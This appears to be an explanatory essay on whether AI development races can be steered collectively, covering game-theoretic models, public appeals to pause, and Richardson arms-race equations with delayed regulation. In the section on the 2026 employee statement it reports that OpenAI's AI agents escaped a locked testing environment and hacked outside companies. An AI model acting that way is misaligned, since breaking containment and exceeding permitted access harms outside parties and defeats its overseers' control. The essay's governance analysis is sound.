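# Can AI development races be steered collectively? Coordination failures and governance responses

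## What it means to steer a race between AI developers

An AI race is a competition in which each developer goes faster, or spends less on safety, because rivals might get ahead. The main competitors at the end of 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are American frontier developers, meaning companies that train models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Meta, Amazon and several Chinese companies are behind them. Many leaders and employees of these companies say that the pace is dangerous, but the companies keep it up. Steering the race means deliberately changing its pace, usually through an arrangement that binds more than one company. Whether anyone can do that depends on what each company gains by going fast, how much danger it sees, and how much it can find out about the others.

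### How close the competitors are

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into a single Intelligence Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second with about 62, based on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts it 5 points above its predecessor's 57. Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranks third with 61. It is Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

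Four points separate first from third, and the order is not stable. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that in early September Google's best model ranked tenth on an earlier version of the same index, and that Meta had just overtaken it. Other tests rank the leaders differently. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index at its release on November 9, against a previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. By November 26 the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had both companies level at 174. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of commercially valuable work, though they thought it poor at software engineering.

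Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind proprietary models, but the size of the gap depends a good deal on how it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days an open-weight model took to match a proprietary model's earlier score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind by that measure on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

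All of these figures describe released models. Anthropic and OpenAI have stronger models in-house, and many of their employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, according to Axios reporting cited by Parekh. Outsiders cannot tell whether the real gap between the two companies is wider or narrower than the public one.

### Why speed can cost safety

The core argument of *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), by a philosopher who works at Anthropic, is that safety work takes time and has to come before the thing it guards against. At each stage of development, people need to learn how to make the next stage safe before they build it. AI models can do much of this research, and Carlsmith thinks it very important that they do, but the time available still matters. Competition shortens that time. It can also lead development teams to skimp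 on safety, as a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues shows (cited in Dasdan, 2026, *The Tragedy of Productivity*).

Carlsmith names three factors on which safe AI development depends. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development carries. *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it. Strength in one factor can partly make up for weakness in the others. A field that learns quickly how to make models safe needs less restraint, but a field that evaluates risk badly will not know when to use the restraint it has. Because capability restraint is an ability, someone can support building it without wanting to hold back AI development now.

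Carlsmith describes two ways a single developer can exercise restraint alone. It can "burn a lead", spending its head start on safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Burning a lead buys only as much time as the lead is long, and judging by the public scores above, Anthropic and OpenAI are only weeks apart. Dropping out leaves the remaining racers as dangerous as they were, though the company that drops out can still publish safety research for them to use. Most of the interest therefore lies in collective restraint, where several developers slow down under an agreement among themselves or a rule from outside.

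### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between holding back and racing. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 2. The payoffs represent whatever the developers care about, such as money, influence or a good future. Racing also risks a catastrophe that would wipe out both developers' gains, so if either one races, both payoffs are multiplied by q, the chance of avoiding it. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

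| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | q, 4q |
| **A races** | 4q, q | 2q, 2q |

The first case is q = 1, where there is no danger. A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their choice alone, is for both to race.

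As the risk of catastrophe grows, racing becomes less attractive. If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4q by racing, so holding back is at least as good when q ≤ 0.75. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, without a contract or outside enforcement, when the chance of catastrophe is at least one in four. The game is then an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back if sure that the other will.

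Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, however. If B races, A gets 2q by racing and q by holding back, so A does better by racing whenever the chance of survival, q, is above zero. Slowing down alone would halve A's payoff without reducing the risk, because in this table B's racing already exposes both developers to all of it.

If A thinks that B will hold back with probability p, holding back is A's better choice when p is at least q/(3(1 − q)). A must be certain that B will hold back when q = 0.75, but needs a probability of only one half when q = 0.6 and one third when q = 0.5. Greater danger therefore lowers the trust that restraint requires, which is mildly encouraging, provided that both players see the danger.

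Carlsmith argues that AI development may well be an assurance game, and that treating it as a prisoner's dilemma makes the problem look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could build superintelligent AI. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have good reason to rush too, since being first means both a lower risk and a better world if humanity survives. But if the rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which only a very large prize would justify. He adds that expectations can then be self-fulfilling, because everyone races if everyone assumes the others will.

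He also points out that the bad equilibrium can disappear if each racer adds its own danger. To show this in the table, let q be the chance of surviving one racer, and suppose the two developers' failures are independent, so that the chance of surviving both is q². If B races, A now gets 2q² by racing and q by holding back. When q is below one half, A does better by holding back even if B races, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium left. But independence is a strong assumption for companies that use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people, and the result holds only if a single racer is more likely than not to cause a catastrophe.

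Disagreement about q is the more serious problem. Suppose A estimates q at 0.5 and B at 0.95. If A holds back, B expects 3.8 from racing and 3 from also holding back, so B races regardless. A can see this and races too, even though it thinks catastrophe is as likely as not. One confident competitor is enough to cause this. B won't hold back on trust, but it would still gain from an agreement that bound them both, since it expects only 1.9 if both race.

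### Five conditions for coordination failure

Dasdan generalises the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players and gives five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy:

1. There are at least two independent decision-makers, and none of them can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays each player more, whatever the others do.
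4. Every player would be better off if all showed restraint than if none did.
5. Something obstructs enforcement: there is no central authority, say, or nobody can monitor the players reliably, or their promises are not credible.

Conditions 3 and 4 together guarantee that universal racing is the only equilibrium of a game played once, and that everyone is worse off there than under universal restraint. Among identical players, the converse also holds. In the table above, condition 4 holds at every q, since 3 is always more than 2q, while condition 3 holds only when q is above 0.75. The theorem therefore cannot establish whether AI development meets condition 3, because that depends on beliefs and payoffs. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races between states as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

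The fifth condition is about whether the bad outcome lasts. Players who meet again and again can threaten to punish a cheat by racing ever after, and Dasdan works out when that threat is enough. Let G be the one-time gain from racing while the others hold back, v the value of mutual restraint over mutual racing, δ the weight a player puts on the next period relative to this one, and ψ the chance that the others detect a cheat. Restraint then sustains itself if

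(1 − δ)G ≤ δψv.

In the table with q = 1, G and v are both 1. If cheating is always detected, cooperation requires a player to value the next period at least half as much as the present one. If cheating is detected one time in four, the player must value it at least 0.8 times as much. Better monitoring therefore lets less patient players cooperate. The result assumes no false alarms and no outside penalties, and nobody has measured patience (δ) or the chance of detection (ψ) for AI companies. A company that expects to win outright within a year or two presumably has a low δ, because it does not expect many more rounds. Dasdan calls the persistence of the AI race a hypothesis, which seems right.

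People who think nobody should slow the race mostly reject condition 4. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. On that view, mutual racing is the better outcome and there is no failure to correct. Others accept that the race is dangerous but worry that slowing it would also do harm. Carlsmith, who wants the ability to slow down, takes several of their worries seriously: restraint could help authoritarian states get ahead, enforcing it internationally could concentrate power, and a clumsy attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. But he argues that people who admit that some realistic futures require restraint, and oppose it anyway, are in effect planning to die in those futures.

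### What steering needs

Steering an AI race requires the same five parts as a speed limit, but each is harder to obtain. A speed limit has a target (50 kilometres an hour), a measurement (the radar gun), a lever (the fine), a rule that links the measurement to the lever (how large the fine is for a given speed over the limit), and someone to enforce it.

A plan to slow AI development has to specify what it should be slower than and when the slowdown should end. A complete halt is the easiest target to define. But as Carlsmith observes, most people who want a slowdown want it so that safety research can continue and development can resume once it is safe, which requires somebody to decide which research may continue and what counts as safe enough.

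Measuring AI capabilities is already difficult. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), a November 2026 update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Even a well-kept index can move for reasons unrelated to the race. When Artificial Analysis revised its benchmarks in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. A rule that relaxed whenever followers were 10 points behind would have relaxed that day because the benchmarks had changed. Scores also vary with how much effort a model is set to use. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest.

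The most promising lever is compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, because frontier work needs a great deal of it and it comes from a narrow supply chain. Carlsmith warns that better algorithms weaken this lever over time, because they make any compute that escapes control more potent and because algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than a data centre. The rule must then specify how far and how soon to pull the lever for a given reading, since a late response may address a situation that has passed. A government can enforce the rule on companies within its own country, but there is no equivalent enforcer between countries.

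A shared wish to slow down supplies none of these parts. Both players in the table already have that wish, since they prefer 3 to 2q in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, yet they still race. A company that is racing as fast as it can may sincerely say, "We would slow down if the others did." In an assurance game, such statements might still help by making each side more confident about the other, but a player needs to know what its rival will do, and it can't infer much about that from a preference that is compatible with racing.

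In August 2026 the race seemed to pause by itself. The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that AI developers had no formal agreement to do either. By mid-November Google had released its four models in seven weeks, and Anthropic and OpenAI had released new flagship models within about a week of each other.

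## Public appeals to slow down, from the 2023 pause letter to the 2026 employee statement

The easiest way to try to slow an AI race is to ask developers to slow down. Such a public appeal, or exhortation, requires no laws or inspectors, but it also leaves the incentives and rules unchanged. People worried about AI have made at least three large appeals since 2023, during which time AI progress sped up.

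### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

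More than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter by March 29, as Fortune (2023) reported, and 27,565 had signed by May 5. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI developers, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from Google's DeepMind but nobody who ran OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

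None of the main developers announced a pause in the next six months, and no government imposed one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but he thought the letter lacked technical nuance. In May Google released a new model, PaLM 2, and said it was already training a successor, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. Some signatories also continued developing AI. Stability AI released its first language models in April, and Musk, who had incorporated the AI company xAI in the same month as the letter, announced it publicly in July.

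In October 2025 the same institute organised a much shorter statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. They ranged from the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Within five weeks OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each released a new flagship model. None of these was a superintelligence, so the releases fell outside the proposed ban, but the companies had not changed course.

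### What the employees asked for

The third appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from employees of frontier developers. They published it a week after OpenAI revealed, on July 21, 2026, that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and 1,324 by August 2, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

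They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", meaning the frontier of automated AI development.

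A company that obeyed the 2023 pause letter would have had to stop while hoping that its rivals did too. The employee statement instead asked for a government to act first, so the signers' companies could carry on in the meantime, and a government can bind all the companies in its country at once. The statement also asked only for the option of slowing down, not for anyone to use it yet, so people could sign whether they thought the time to slow down was now or might never come. Carlsmith similarly separates the ability to restrain AI development from the decision to restrain it.

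The statement sets no deadline or threshold and lists no tools, so it is hard to say what would count as the government refusing. About a week later, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. It says the US government could already require American companies to pace their work with essentially no further preparation, though preparation would make the policy cheaper and more effective. If that is right, the main obstacle is a lack of political will rather than a lack of tools.

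### Why the appeals did not slow the race

A developer that read any of these appeals learned little about what its rivals would do next. The 2023 signatories wanted every key developer to pause at once because they saw this problem, but they could not guarantee that all of them would. In one case of the game-theoretic model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states in an assurance game keep racing because neither can be sure the other will stop. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in a comment on the employee statement that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But Bessent was rejecting an American pause, while the employees had asked for an international effort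 because nobody wants to pause alone.

A lack of assurance that rivals will also pause can't fully explain why companies don't slow down. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and no rival had promised to do the same. Companies evidently can stop alone, at least briefly, when continuing threatens them directly.

Another explanation is that nobody agreed where to stop or when to start again. The 2023 letter set a threshold and a minimum length for the pause, but OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so other developers would have struggled to tell whether a model still in training was "more powerful" than GPT-4. The signatories also wanted the pause to produce safety protocols that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", a criminal-law standard with no engineering test. The 2025 statement sets two conditions for lifting the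 ban but names nobody to decide when they have been met. Vagueness was probably not decisive, though, since the appeal with the clearest terms got no pause and the vaguest one attracted the most senior insiders.

There was also no way to check whether labs were complying with the pause letter. No model released in the six months after it clearly surpassed GPT-4, so a person who watched only the releases might have concluded that everyone was complying, even though Google was training Gemini. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models how slow detection makes cheating on a pacing deal more attractive. In its model, a firm that races in secret for a time L while its rival develops at a fraction g of full speed gains a lasting lead of L(1 − g). If the rival develops at half speed, six months of undetected cheating produces a three-month lead, which is far larger than the gap between the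 public models of Anthropic and OpenAI.

A company that ignores an appeal risks very little beyond some bad press. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. In that model, even a real but limited disaster changes little unless it also changes the payoffs. It can make things worse if each side thinks it is the safer one. In Carlsmith's two-country example, if the rival is certain to race, winning lowers the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points, so a country that sees extinction as worse has more reason to win. A frightening appeal therefore helps when the players think their rivals might hold back, but backfires when they are sure their rivals won't.

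Three appeals are too few to show which explanation matters most, particularly since all three lacked assurance, monitoring and penalties. An appeal among competitors can still work. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that the early researchers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. But most of these researchers worked at universities on public grants, so their funders could enforce the guidelines, and few had a product to sell.

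### What anyone would have done with the time

The people who could have paused in 2023 may have seen no point in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense then because nobody had a good use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models fail in ways that researchers can learn from, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He therefore proposes a three-step plan for pacing, which begins with embedding outside evaluators in each company.

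The objection is older than the pause letter. Grace's 2022 list of reasons people gave for not slowing AI includes the idea that safety work goes best just before someone builds the dangerous system, so developers should get as close as possible and then stop. She thought many of the reasons were at least somewhat wrong. This one depends heavily on developers stopping when their models are most valuable and, if AI is by then doing much of the research, when progress is fastest. They could hardly do that unless someone had already built a mechanism for stopping.

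The 2023 signatories listed uses for the pause, many of which did not involve experiments on models. They wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of compute, an auditing and certification system, and liability for harm that AI causes. None of this required a model that could act as an agent. More than three years later, Amodei himself signed a statement that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development. He is probably right that alignment researchers would have learned little from an extra six months with GPT-4, but the case for using the time to build institutions looks stronger now than it did in 2023.

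Six months is little time to set up a regulator, though, and a letter could not make a legislature start. The time gained might not have lasted either, since in Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations the effect of a one-off cut tends to fade as each side keeps reacting to the other.

### Warnings that rivals do not believe

Appeals to slow down usually come with a warning, and a warning from a competitor is easy to doubt. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from 2026, describes how such doubt can prevent joint action even when the evidence is strong. In the model, two competing labs each have a private system for detecting that AI is becoming dangerous. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

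A lab that starts the safety project may lose its place in the race, so each lab waits for too high a level of risk before acting, and even compelling warnings fail to trigger joint action. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, hysteresis being the tendency of a system to stay in a state after the conditions that produced it have changed. A lab that wants its rival to take a danger seriously also has a reason to disclose only the most alarming evidence. The rival knows this and trusts the evidence less.

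Some invented numbers show how the problems combine. Lab B thinks there is a 20% chance of serious danger. Lab A's system raises an alarm 80% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't. If B is sure that A reports honestly, an alarm raises B's estimate to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. Now suppose B suspects that A would report an alarm half the time even when its system was silent. B then expects many more false alarms, so the same report raises its estimate to only 0.18/(0.18 + 0.44), or 29%. If B acts only when its estimate reaches 50%, it does nothing, although A's evidence is genuine. If fear of falling behind has raised that threshold to 70%, B does nothing even when it fully trusts the report.

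The paper's remedy is for rivals to be close to verifying the evidence themselves. This is difficult at the frontier, where the most worrying evidence may come from an unreleased model that no rival can test.

Many people suspect the motives behind these warnings and appeals. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. Beijing dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), published by the Chinese state-run Global Times, attributed the September calls to a wish to keep control of the market, and noted that the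 same companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Global Times has its own motives, but outsiders can't easily judge the companies' sincerity from this behavior, because a company caught in a race would act this way whether or not it was sincere.

Even a warning that everyone believes may not slow a rival down. In Ding's model, everyone accepts the warning as true. But dangerous findings come more often from advanced projects, so the rival also takes the warning as a sign that the sender may have made progress worth chasing. Suppose speeding up is worth 10 to the rival if the sender has made such progress and 2 if not, and has downsides worth 6, including the extra risk that the warning has confirmed. The rival then gains by speeding up whenever it thinks progress is more likely than not. Developers with more to lose from being chased keep quiet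 more often, which makes a published warning weaker evidence of progress, but the rival may still speed up some of the time.

Ding concludes that if a developer's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt everyone, voluntary warnings reduce that risk on balance. Defenders can act on the warnings, for example by patching software. A general appeal to slow down helps less in this way because it gives defenders nothing specific to fix.

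### What appeals can still achieve

A public appeal can change what people know about each other's views. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the employee statement because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. When chief scientists at rival companies publicly sign the same description of the danger, each company has less reason to fear that a rival sees no danger and will race regardless.

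Signatures are only a rough measure of belief. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted soon after the pause letter that not all signatories fully agreed with it and that someone had maliciously added false names. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a saved copy of the employee statement's first-day list, on which 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous. Anonymous signatures show support, but a rival can't tell whether the signers have any say over the next training run.

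Appeals can also give politicians and executives something to endorse. Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the employee statement within a week and called for mandatory rules (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Amodei linked to the statement in September when he set out his plan. Musk replied that Amodei was right, and Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to the Global Times. Schulman wanted the companies to go further and start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But competitors who publicly discuss slowing down together can look like a cartel, and the employee statement has since come up in an antitrust suit.

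## Richardson's arms-race equations and the effect of delay

Developers who cut back after an appeal still watch each other, so what happens next depends on how strongly they react. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, developed the standard model of such reactions, which he began working on while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) compares its place in the study of arms races to that of supply and demand curves in economics. Adding one more term to the model also shows how quickly a regulator would have to respond to a race.

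### Two rivals reacting to each other

Let x and y be the efforts of developers A and B, for instance what each spends per year on making its models more capable. Richardson's equations for how fast the two efforts change are

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h.

A's effort rises in proportion to B's, at rate k. It falls in proportion to A's own effort, at rate a, because effort is a burden. The constant g is a push that doesn't depend on B's effort. Richardson thought of it as a grievance between nations, but for an AI company it could be demand from customers. The letters l, b and h play the same roles for B.

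To see when such a race settles down, suppose the two efforts are in balance, and A then raises its effort by one unit and keeps it there. B's effort rises until the extra burden offsets the extra threat, which happens when it has gone up by l/b. If A responds to that increase in the same way, it adds (k/a) × (l/b). When this product is less than one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race settles. When it is more than one, each round is larger. The race is therefore stable if

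ab > kl.

The algebra confirms this. Let X and Y be the distances of the two efforts from their balance. Eliminating Y leaves X″ + (a + b)X′ + (ab − kl)X = 0, whose solutions grow or shrink at the rates ½[−(a + b) ± √((a − b)² + 4kl)]. Both rates are negative exactly when ab exceeds kl.

The outcome also depends on what the rivals react to. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* include a version in which each side responds only to the gap between the two efforts. That race always settles, because a side that has caught up has no further reason to increase its effort. Endless growth requires a stronger motive, such as each side wanting a lead. Smith gives the example of Britain's policy before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Two countries cannot both achieve this, and the same is true of two AI companies that each want to be ahead.

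### How well the equations fit real arms races

Applying these equations to AI developers is only illustrative. Nobody has estimated k or a for an AI company, and it isn't obvious whether "effort" should mean spending, compute or something else. The model also has a fairly poor record with actual arms races.

Richardson tested the equations on the military budgets of two alliances, France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. Their combined spending rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that both alliances had the same k and the same a, and plotted each year's increase in the total against the total. The four points lay almost on a straight line with a slope of 0.73 per year, which is his estimate of k − a. But four points are very few, and a good fit does not show that the alliances were reacting to each other. Smith notes that spending can also grow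 exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or because both sides are responding to a third party.

Later tests gave the equations less support. *Arms Race Modeling* examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as being in an arms race and found that in most pairs, each side's spending was independent of the other's. India and Pakistan fitted the equations better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship then seems to have broken down, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Smith concludes that evidence for stable equations of this kind is limited. He also warns that researchers have so much freedom to choose measures and periods that they can keep searching until the model confirms what they already believed.

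The same doubt applies to AI. Two companies might both double their spending because customers keep buying. In that case g is large and k is small, and an agreement that weakened their reactions to each other would change little. The calculations below assume that the companies are reacting to each other.

### What a one-off cut achieves

Suppose A and B both have k = 0.9 per year, a = 0.6 per year and g = 0. Adding the two equations shows that their combined effort grows at the rate k − a, or 0.3 per year, so it doubles every 2.3 years.

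If both cut their effort by 20%, their total effort returns to its old level in ln(1/0.8)/0.3 = 0.74 years, or about nine months. If A alone cuts by 20%, the total falls by only 10% and recovers in about four months. At that point A is 6% below its old level and B is 6% above its own.

The joint cut delays every later level of effort by nine months. That delay could be valuable to safety researchers, but it happens only once. To hold effort roughly level, developers would have to cut it by another 20% every nine months, which would take a standing rule rather than an appeal.

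Changing how strongly the developers react to each other has a lasting effect. If k falls from 0.9 to 0.5 for both, effort shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per year instead of growing at 0.3. If only B's reaction rate falls to 0.5, growth still slows from 0.3 to 0.07 per year, but B's effort settles at about three quarters of A's, which B may well find unacceptable.

A third competitor makes the race harder to stabilize. Smith points out that three countries can be unstable together even when every pair of them is stable. If three identical developers each react to both of the others with k = 0.5 and a = 0.6, their total effort grows at 2k − a, or 0.4 per year, which is faster than in the original two-company race. With a still at 0.6, k would have to fall below 0.3 to stabilize the three-company race.

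In the model, an appeal generally shifts the level of effort, while steering has to change how the rivals react to each other. There are exceptions. The constant g can be negative, meaning that the rivals would reduce their effort if they did not alarm each other. There is then a threshold above which effort grows and below which it shrinks. Richardson's line puts the threshold for the four European powers at about £195 million. Taken literally, this means a joint cut of just over 2% in 1909 would have reversed the arms race. Four data points are too few to support that conclusion, but the example shows that a modest cut can matter a great deal near a threshold. Smith also cites work on military technologies with increasing returns, where a race can have both a high and a low resting point and arms control might move it from one to the other.

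An appeal might also lower k, if the common knowledge it creates makes companies react less sharply to a rival's next model. Without some measure of k, we cannot tell whether the 2026 employee statement did this.

### Slow reactions between the rivals

The equations so far assume that both developers react immediately. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, introduce a delay by replacing the current efforts on the right-hand side of Richardson's equations with earlier ones. They prove that a race that would otherwise settle becomes unstable once the delay passes a critical value, and that longer delays never restore stability. This critical value is a third of the one in earlier work by Hill.

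For two identical developers, the formula reduces to π/(2(a + k)). The calmed race with k = 0.5 and a = 0.6 therefore becomes unstable when the delay exceeds about 17 months. The lead then swings back and forth by growing amounts, because each developer responds to a gap that has already closed.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. But their result depends on each side being slow to notice its own burden as well as its rival's effort, and an AI company presumably learns its own costs fairly promptly. If only the news about the rival is late, a race that would settle without delay still settles, however long the delay is. This follows from a standard result in *Dynamics of a Mathematical Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Population Model* (2017), a paper on blood-cell production that uses the same type of equation. Late news can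 even slow an unstable race. With k = 0.9, a = 0.6 and a six-month lag in learning what the rival is doing, effort grows at 0.21 per year instead of 0.3. Delay is more clearly harmful when it affects whoever is trying to control the race.

### A regulator who acts on old readings

Suppose a regulator wants to hold the developers' combined effort at some target. Let E be the excess over the target, and p the rate at which the excess grows if nobody intervenes. For the two identical developers, p is k − a. A fixed part of the regulator's rule cancels growth at the target itself. On top of that, the regulator uses proportional feedback, pushing effort down at a rate equal to c times the excess. But it only knows the excess of T years ago, so

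dE/dt = pE(t) − cE(t − T).

The response must be stronger than the growth, so c must exceed p, but it can't be too strong. A regulator that reacts hard to an old reading keeps pushing effort down after the excess has gone. Effort then falls far below the target, the regulator relaxes too late, and the next swing is larger.

At the strongest workable response, E swings in a wave that neither grows nor fades. Putting a wave of frequency ω into the equation gives two conditions, p = c cos(ωT) and ω = c sin(ωT). Dividing the second by the first gives

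tan(ωT)/(ωT) = 1/(pT).

For a wave slow enough that ωT is less than a quarter turn, the left side is greater than one. Such a wave exists only if pT is less than one, and any c between p and p/cos(ωT) then brings E back to zero. As pT approaches one, that range shrinks to nothing, and beyond that point no strength of response brings E back to zero. This is a special case of a result that the mathematician Hayes first obtained. *Stability region and critical delay* (Nishiguchi, 2021) gives another proof of Hayes's result.

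A quantity growing at rate p doubles every 0.69/p years, so the delay must be shorter than 1.44 doubling times. If effort doubles every nine months, the limit is 13 months. The delay runs from a change in the race to the moment a response takes effect, so it includes collecting the data, agreeing on what it means, making a decision and waiting for companies to comply.

The regulator has very little room for error well before the limit. For a nine-month doubling time, c must always exceed 0.92 per year, and the table gives the strongest response that still works.

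| Delay | Strongest workable c (per year) |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.7 |
| 6 months | 2.6 |
| 9 months | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 1.04 |
| 13 months or more | none |

If the delay is three months, a regulator can misjudge the right strength several-fold and still succeed, but a 12-month delay leaves a workable range about 12% wide. Nobody knows the system's growth rate that precisely.

### How far a better rule relaxes the limit

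A regulator can also use how fast the excess was changing at the time of the reading to estimate where effort is now. Ho, Silva and colleagues, in *Real and Complex Stabilization*, give the exact limit for controllers that combine the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. Such a controller can stabilise a process of this kind only if pT is less than two. Using the rate of change therefore doubles the tolerable delay, to 26 months for a nine-month doubling time.

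More sophisticated rules do not remove the problem. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) shows that if a process grows exponentially by itself, a fixed linear rule can cope with every delay from zero only up to some finite limit. The paper adds that, for the simplest such process, the rule that comes closest to this limit is not meant for practical use, because small errors could upset it. Rules that vary over time can do better in theory.

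A regulator that knew the growth rate, the delay and the effect of its own past actions exactly could calculate the present excess from the old reading, and the fixed limit would disappear. But it would be relying on a forecast, in which any error in the old reading grows with p × T. If p × T is 1, an error equal to 10% of the target grows to 27% by the time the regulator acts. If p × T is 2, it grows to 74%.

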